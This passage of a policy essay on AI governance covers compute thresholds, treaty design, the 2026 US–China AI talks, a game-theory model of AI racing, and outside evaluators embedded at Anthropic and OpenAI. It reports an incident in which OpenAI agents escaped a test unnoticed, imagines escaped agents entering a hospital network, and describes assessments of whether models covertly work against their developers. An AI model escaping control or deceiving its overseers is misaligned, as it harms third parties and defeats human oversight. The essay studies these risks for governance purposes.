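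A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, falling below 10²⁵ after about 15 months. A model that used just enough training compute to be covered by SB 53 when the law took effect in January 2026 could have an equally capable successor in spring 2027 that uses too little to trigger even the EU's presumption.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, since the Llama 3.1 models imply much faster progress than the two earlier generations, and the researchers cannot explain why. They get a higher figure, about ninefold, by following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. An older estimate is much lower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency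 of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | What replaces 10²⁶ after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7 times | 53 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama 2 only | 4 times | 20 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
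| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 times | 13 months | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | 20 times | 9 months | 2.5 × 10²³ |

Some improvements pay off only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design saves almost nothing in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. The two-year figures in the table assume that gains are the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. If gains shrink in smaller runs, the compute required would fall more slowly as it got lower, and the figures would be too low.

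Other factors could make a threshold outdated sooner. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model and can therefore be better than their own training compute suggests. A rule that counts only a model's own training would miss the stronger model's contribution. The AI Act's preamble partly addresses this by counting the operations used to generate synthetic training data. McCandlish also expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

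The case against a fixed threshold depends little on which estimate is right. Even at the pace of the 2010s, the threshold would be off by a factor of ten after about four and a half years. Agreements that would monitor large clusters of chips have the same problem, because the clusters that matter get smaller over time.

### Five years, or thirty-seven

The Council of Europe took five years, from 2019 to 2024, to get from its first committee on AI to a treaty open for signature. If training efficiency had improved sixfold every year, a model at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the committee's first draft could have been matched with about 1.3 × 10²² operations by the day of signature, less than a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. That rate may well not hold over such a range, but a fixed compute threshold would still have been a poor choice for the treaty.

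Updating an existing treaty is no quicker. The Council adopted the modernised text of Convention 108 in 2018, 37 years after the original, though formal work on the revision began only around 2011. The drafting took about seven years, and the revised text is still not in force. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that policymaking "was built for a slower world", but it is referring to national legislation, which is usually much faster than treaty revision.

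### Wording without a number

One solution is to leave out the compute threshold, as the AI Convention does. It defines an AI system roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition resembles the Budapest Convention's definition of a computer system and will probably last just as well. It covers both a spam filter and the most capable model in the world, and gains in efficiency will not exclude either.

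This definition suits the AI Convention's main purpose, because someone wrongly refused a benefit by a small model needs the same right to complain as someone refused by a large one. But a government cannot use it to decide which companies to inspect before they train a model. A treaty could add that developers of "highly capable" models must take special care, but each party would then decide which models qualified. The cybercrime treaty's parties could settle doubts about phones by agreeing on what phones do. Deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to regulate would be more like the dispute over Article 32, where the committee had no agreed answer to record.

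### Testing what a model can do

Regulators could instead set the threshold by capability. Anthropic suggests that this may eventually make sense, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. For example, a rule might cover any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. Such a rule would be based on the danger itself, so developers could not avoid it by training more efficiently.

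Tests also go out of date. Ho and colleagues note that within years or even months, most benchmarks become too easy to tell the best models apart. Their combined scale is meant to solve this by linking old tests to new ones, and a treaty could in principle set its threshold on such a scale. But the scale reduces each model to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better at programming and worse at interpreting images than their overall capability predicted, so a model with an average overall score could still be very good at breaking into computers. Scores also vary with the instructions, tools and computing power a model is given, so two governments could test the same model and disagree.

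OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which expresses how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. Under his proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ considerably in what they can do.

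Capability tests might work better as a reason to review a compute threshold than as a replacement for it. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of the simulations without any acceleration. That is too unreliable to change legal duties automatically, but it would be good enough to prompt a review.

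### A framework with annexes

A treaty could also put its principles in the main text and its numerical thresholds in a part that is easier to change. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine framework conventions, which begin with general obligations and leave the details to later protocols. They think such a treaty may be the best option for AI, but warn that many framework conventions have achieved little. They therefore recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and, on issues where states already agree, specific and enforceable duties from the start. They also criticize proposals that copy existing institutions on the basis of loose analogies.

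Protocols alone would not keep a threshold current, because states are slow to ratify them. An annex can be updated much faster if the treaty lets a majority amend it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, the parties can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. This takes a two-thirds vote, with majorities among both developing and developed countries. The change binds all parties six months after they receive formal notice. The parties meet every year, so a problem discovered just after one meeting would take about 18 months to correct.

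An AI treaty with the same procedure could roughly keep pace. At sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 15 in 18 months, so the parties would have to set each threshold well below the level that worried them. They could also write an automatic yearly reduction into the treaty and vote only to depart from it. This is the most promising of the three replies, and it keeps a threshold that a government can check against a developer's records.

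Chemicals are easier than compute to regulate with a numerical limit. A tonne of a particular refrigerant does as much damage to the ozone layer now as it did in 1987, so the parties need to revise its limit only when they want a stricter policy. With compute, they would have to lower the threshold regularly just to keep the same policy.

A falling threshold would also soon cover ordinary developers. If it started at 10²⁵ operations and fell sixfold a year to track a fixed capability, it would reach 10²³ in about two and a half years. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission uses 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. At that threshold, an annex that still covered every model of the same capability would apply to many companies and universities. A revenue test like Anthropic's would exempt most of them, but it would also exempt a small company whose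 model was just as dangerous.

The hardest part may be persuading governments to accept the vote. EU countries let the Commission move the threshold in the AI Act because they already share a parliament, a court and a long habit of delegating such decisions. The United States has no such arrangement with the countries that would outvote it. In the negotiations on the AI Convention, it refused even general obligations for private companies unless each government could choose whether to accept them. A treaty could let countries exempt themselves from a change by objecting to it, as the convention on trade in endangered species does for changes to its lists of protected animals and plants. But few countries are home to frontier developers, so one objection could exempt a large share of the models the annex was meant to cover.

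## The US–China talks of 2026

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a treaty that either country rejected would not cover much of what it was meant to govern. Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention spread because joining them gave governments something they already wanted. It is much less clear that the United States and China want the same thing from AI. Their presidents discussed AI at three summits in 2026, after two years without an official dialogue on it. So far they have promised in writing to exchange views and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

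### What members of the older treaties gained

The main benefit of joining the Budapest Convention is help with evidence from abroad, but it is smaller than the long list of parties suggests. Fidler (2025), in *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention*, explains that the Budapest Convention largely leaves the terms of legal assistance to national law and to separate treaties between states. Its own rules for states without such a treaty are fairly limited. Many members therefore still needed agreements with the United States, whose companies hold vast amounts of digital evidence, and Washington has been reluctant to negotiate them. A government could reform its criminal code, join the convention and still struggle to get a suspect's messages from a server in California.

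Joining Convention 108 makes it easier to transfer personal data between members and can also help with access to the EU market. Under the GDPR, the European Commission can declare that a country protects data adequately, and companies can then send personal data there without special safeguards. Under Recital 105, the Commission should take membership of Convention 108 into account. But membership is not required. Japan obtained an adequacy decision in 2019 while only an observer to the convention.

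Countries give up little by taking on the duties that earn these rewards, since they benefit from having a hacking law or a privacy law anyway. Holding back the development of AI would be a much greater sacrifice, because a rival might build whatever the other country had given up. A treaty could offer something valuable in exchange, most obviously advanced chips and access to the best models. The research institute Brookings lists both China's access to American models and the export controls on AI chips among the issues the US–China dialogue needs to address. However, Washington is trying to keep those chips and models from China.

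### Two commitments in writing

Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks did not last. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

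Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US administration.

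Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of the results.

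Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese and American wording on AI, which is almost identical. The governments establish a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. These are the firmest commitments of the year because both sides published them, but neither requires a government to test, limit or delay a model.

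The two texts use different names for the technology. The American text calls it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Yet *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". The difference has no practical effect, but it is a reason to be careful with one government's account of what both have agreed.

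The incident channel could be useful to both countries even if they go on competing in AI. Suppose agents escape from an American company's test, as OpenAI's did in July, and enter the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and have to decide whether the US government ordered it. A quick message from Washington explaining the accident could prevent retaliation.

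But to give a warning, Washington would have to admit that an American company had lost control of its agents, and it might reveal some of what those agents can do. It could report only what it knew. In July, OpenAI was slow to notice the escape, and California's law did not require the company to report it. A warning system between governments therefore depends on companies telling their own government promptly.

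Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that no public statement explains who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert. The Budapest Convention, by contrast, lists what its police contact points can ask for.

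Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 memorandum that created that link between Washington and Moscow was much more specific. It set out the cable route and the equipment at each end, and it required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would extend to how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Both governments had announced a further exchange for November, but the official Chinese account of that month's summit does not mention one.

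The Chinese list from September also describes co-operation on drugs, which has gone much further. Police and drug agencies from the two countries had jointly solved several cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and caught dozens of suspects. Rivalry over AI evidently does not stop the two governments from working together against criminals both want to catch.

### Different accounts of Shenzhen

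Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" for AI were necessary, but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses a slightly different phrase, and adds that the two men discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition.

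The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should co-ordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two sides agreed, though it does report that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

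Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. In the same sentence, he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, because a drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human involvement would break the first but probably not the second.

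Bessent's claim is plausible, because Xi has spoken publicly about human control and the two countries had already reached a similar understanding on nuclear weapons. But the claim rests on one side's description of a private conversation, which Bessent gave while listing the trip's achievements. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

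An unwritten understanding can influence how leaders behave, particularly if they trust each other. But a general has no text to check a new weapon against, and a future president may not feel bound by the understanding. Prosecutors in two countries that have joined the Budapest Convention can at least compare their statutes.

Trump also made clear in Shenzhen that he did not want a wider agreement. He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His position makes a global treaty modelled on the older conventions unlikely while he is in office, though it does not rule out a bilateral deal with China.

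### Protecting a lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders' meeting was friendly but left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

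Bessent argued that keeping humans involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Two armies can indeed both want a person to approve an attack while companies in their countries compete to build better models. But he also said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that believes this will see limits on its own laboratories as a threat to its security.

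The two governments also disagree about how Chinese companies have been catching up. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing models.

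Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed American official told the agency that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Parties to the Budapest Convention outlaw the same acts, but the United States and China would struggle to do so with distillation, because Washington sees it as close to theft and Beijing sees it as ordinary engineering.

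On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would apply to deploying restricted models abroad, but not to foreigners using them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

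Both countries want to prevent misuse, since neither benefits if a criminal gang gets a model that is good at hacking. They could probably agree on rules against supplying such models to criminals. The American chip controls, however, are meant to limit what China itself can build.

### An illustrative example

A simple example from game theory helps explain why states can agree on crime more easily than on restraint. In the example, two rival states each make one choice without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and show only how good each outcome is for a state.

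In the first case, each state chooses whether to enforce laws against cybercrime. In the second, each chooses whether to hold back on developing more powerful AI or race ahead. The third case is the same as the second, except that any racing creates a danger that takes 2 points from each state. For example, an AI system might escape human control and do damage everywhere.

| | Both enforce or restrain | Only one does | Neither does |
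|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 3 each | 1 for the enforcer, 0 for the other | 0 each |
| AI, no shared danger | 3 each | 0 for the restrainer, 4 for the racer | 1 each |
| AI, shared danger of 2 | 3 each | −2 for the restrainer, 2 for the racer | −1 each |

A state does better by enforcing cybercrime law whether or not its rival does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if the rival also enforces, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does not. A treaty still helps, because co-operation raises the result from 1 to 3, but it doesn't depend on trust or inspectors, since no state has to worry about being the only one to keep its word.

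Without a shared danger, racing in AI is the better choice for a state whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have preferred the 3 it would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a treaty would not by itself change either state's incentives.

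Because of the shared danger, each state does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, restraint is now better than racing, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If the rival races, racing is still better, with a payoff of −1 rather than −2.

The decision then depends on the probability p that the rival will hold back. Restraint has an expected payoff of 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, and racing has one of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. Restraint is better only if p is greater than one half. More generally, for a danger of size D, the threshold is 1/D. If the danger is 4, a one-in-four chance that the rival will hold back makes the two choices equal. If the danger is below 1, racing is better however trustworthy the rival is.

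Both states must also believe that racing is dangerous. Suppose one state puts the danger at 4 and the other puts it at one half. The second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, because its payoff would be −4 if it held back and −3 if it raced. A government could therefore be entirely convinced that racing is dangerous and still race because it thinks its rival is not convinced.

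Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judge that neither the United States nor China is ready to slow down, though the two have plenty to discuss. Their behaviour is consistent with seeing no shared danger, but also with seeing one and distrusting each other. Talks about risk are much more valuable in the second case, because they can bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together.

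But assurances alone are weak evidence. In the third case, a state that secretly plans to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and −1 if its rival races, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990. A promise is more convincing if the other side can check it.

A more hopeful argument is that real states deal with each other year after year. Suppose the second case repeats every year, and each state responds to a breach by racing from then on. A state that cheats gains 1 point in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile as long as its government gives each year at least a third as much weight as the year before. This argument has helped explain many kinds of co-operation between rivals. But it assumes that the rival notices the breach quickly and that one year's lead does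 not become permanent, and neither assumption is safe in AI.

### A treaty that rivals did agree on

The UN cybercrime convention is good evidence that rivals can still negotiate a treaty about technology. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Russia had proposed it and many Western governments had opposed the idea, yet the United States joined the consensus that adopted it. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that the Council of Europe's cybercrime division called the text a "major political achievement".

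The negotiators could agree partly because they left out most of what divided them. Governments had defined cybercrime in very different ways. Fidler describes a Russian and Chinese approach that included threats to state security, while the African Union and the Arab League had extended the definition to political insults and spreading religious fanaticism. Russia's first draft for the UN contained vague offences of extremism and terrorism. The final text is much closer to the Budapest Convention's list of ordinary crimes, such as breaking into a computer.

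The UN convention also offers members its own detailed rules on legal assistance, which cover electronic evidence of serious crimes in general and, in some cases, of any crime. Fidler therefore considers it essentially a global treaty on mutual legal assistance. If the United States joined, a government that has no such treaty with Washington would gain more from the UN convention than from the Budapest Convention.

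Members can keep considerable control over sensitive cases. A state can refuse to extradite a suspect if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is really meant to punish the person for, say, their religion or political opinions. Rivals can therefore co-operate against ordinary criminals without promising to hand over dissidents.

To get this broad agreement, the negotiators accepted less certainty about how members will use their powers. The human rights safeguards go further than those in earlier UN crime treaties, and many governments consider them comparable to the Budapest Convention's. But each country applies them through its own legal system, and critics doubt that they will restrain China or Russia. The Budapest Convention's parties can at least vet a candidate's laws before inviting it to join, whereas a universal treaty is open to any government.

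The negotiators also postponed part of the dispute. The UN has promised talks on a supplementary protocol. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo expect Russia to propose its extremism offences again there, but they doubt Russia will win enough support.

Some criticism of the text goes too far. The convention lets states limit the offence of illegal access to intruders with "dishonest or other criminal intent". Critics fear that the word "criminal", which is not in the Budapest version, will help governments prosecute journalists. Fidler replies that the phrase appears in a clause that can only narrow the offence. A government could already prosecute a journalist for entering a computer system under the broader basic offence, which is in both treaties.

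Many governments have signed the convention, but only three have ratified it. The American decision matters most because the United States holds most of the data that foreign investigators want. When the convention opened for signature, Fidler thought Washington might accept its list of crimes but balk at sharing evidence on so many other crimes. Even when governments agree on which criminals to catch, the country holding most of the evidence may feel it would give more evidence than it received.

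The UN convention is therefore a reasonable model for a treaty against criminals who use AI. Two rival states could agree to punish anyone who uses AI to rob banks or make a pathogen, and to share evidence. Both would benefit from enforcing these rules, as with cybercrime, and neither would have to slow its own AI laboratories.

The convention is much weaker evidence that rivals would limit the AI systems they build themselves, because it did not require any government to give up a technology that government considered important to its security. The United States would not accept general duties for its private companies even when it negotiated the AI Convention with allies. It is unlikely to accept stricter duties in a treaty with China unless both governments come to believe that racing endangers them and each has good reason to think the other will stop.

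## A few companies and their outside evaluators

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, a handful of companies would have to carry out the limits. As of December 2026, three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models on the market. Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention deal with large numbers of ordinary organisations and offenders, whereas a frontier developer knows far more about its models than any regulator does, and its government may badly want it to succeed.

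### Companies as holders of evidence

The Budapest Convention deals with technology companies mainly as holders of evidence about their customers. Its first article defines a service provider as an entity that lets users communicate by computer, or that stores or processes data for such a service or its users. Article 18 requires each party to let its authorities order anyone in the country to hand over specified computer data, and order any provider offering services there to hand over subscriber information. Subscriber information covers a customer's identity, address, telephone number and payment details, but not the content of messages.

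The 2022 protocol would speed this up across borders. Article 7 lets investigators send an order for subscriber information straight to a provider in another member country. If the provider refuses or misses the deadline, which is at least 30 days, the investigators can enforce the order only through the provider's government. That government should then try to serve the order within 45 days and give the provider no more than 20 days to comply. A country can opt out of Article 7 when it joins the protocol.

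Suppose a blackmailer in Lisbon uses an American company's chatbot to write threatening emails. If both countries had joined the protocol without opting out, Portuguese police could order the company to name the account holder. The company might object that it is not a service provider, because its users talk to a program, not to one another. Even if it complied, Portugal would learn nothing about how the company trained the model or tested it for dangerous abilities.

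A company loses little by naming a customer, but an AI treaty would require access to details of how the company trains its models, which are among its most valuable secrets.

### How concentrated the frontier is

The computing power behind AI is concentrated in two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing clusters. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in this dataset and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of the capacity, up from 40 per cent in 2019. These shares are rough, because the data cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and predate the largest sites of 2026.

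More recent evidence suggests that China is still well behind. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites rather than the countries' total capacity, and Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad.

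A regulator of frontier training would supervise perhaps half a dozen companies, too few to build up precedents case by case as data-protection authorities do.

Such a regulator would also struggle to understand what it was regulating. An inspector can understand a hotel's guest records without the hotel's help, but testing a finished frontier model can miss much of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out that some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses internally long before release. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a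 model, and outsiders can check these only from inside the company.

### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. He called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow AI development. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. The company explained it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

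Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

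This is an improvement on earlier terms. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, it saw only the report itself, and Anthropic could have blocked publication (disclosed in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic did not do so and made no redactions.

METR soon used the new access to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Nobody outside the company could have established this from its products alone. The report led to calls for new regulation.

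But readers cannot check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also describes a broader right to redact than EconoTimes reported, covering any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to indicate which of them depended on redacted material. However, much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence they would most want to check.

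### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would each work inside the company on a limited subject: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

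Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the clearest terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It pays for computing but not for the assessment.

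OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. This restriction is serious because a government can obtain and test a released model but has no easy way to learn about an internal one. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation being assessed.

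Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

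Transluce considers its access "not comparable" to an employee's. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

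Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and Nightingale's researchers warned that the restrictions might keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible assessors but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

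### If a company changes its mind

Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for their daily work but not for their authority. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies.

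METR's work does have one advantage over American bank supervision, because METR publishes its conclusions while bank examiners' reports are confidential. Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, but publication still puts some pressure on companies. If Anthropic expelled METR after an unwelcome finding, customers and legislators would notice.

Both companies have also signed up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could replace a demanding evaluator with another and still keep this pledge. If a company had written its arrangement with an evaluator into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow, it could still change the arrangement, but it would have to publish and explain any important change.

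### What another country can demand

No treaty gives a foreign government the access that METR has at Anthropic. Britain has come closest, by agreement with the companies. Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told MPs on 3 December that the country's AI Security Institute has "strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and tests the most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Under this kind of arrangement, a company can decide whether to submit each new model.

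Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's report on the company and asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the omitted information could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

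Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is sound, because the harm White described would come from competitors reading the report, though Anthropic might still fear a leak. A Commons committee also has little power to compel a company in California to produce documents.

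The EU has stronger legal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine. This power comes from the EU's control of its own market, and is much less certain to cover a model that a company never offers there. If a country with a few million consumers passed the same law, developers might leave rather than comply.

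### Companies and the writing of rules

Governments that know less than the companies they regulate tend to need those companies' help to write the rules. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

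The provision on evaluators matters because Anthropic now chooses and hosts its own evaluators. Licensing would let a government set standards for their competence and independence, and remove those who failed to meet them. Without licensing, the companies would have more influence over who counts as qualified. Anthropic could answer that very few people can do this work and that a slow licensing system might exclude some of them.

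Companies also recruit people with government experience. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, questioned the government about this and called it a clear conflict of interest (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

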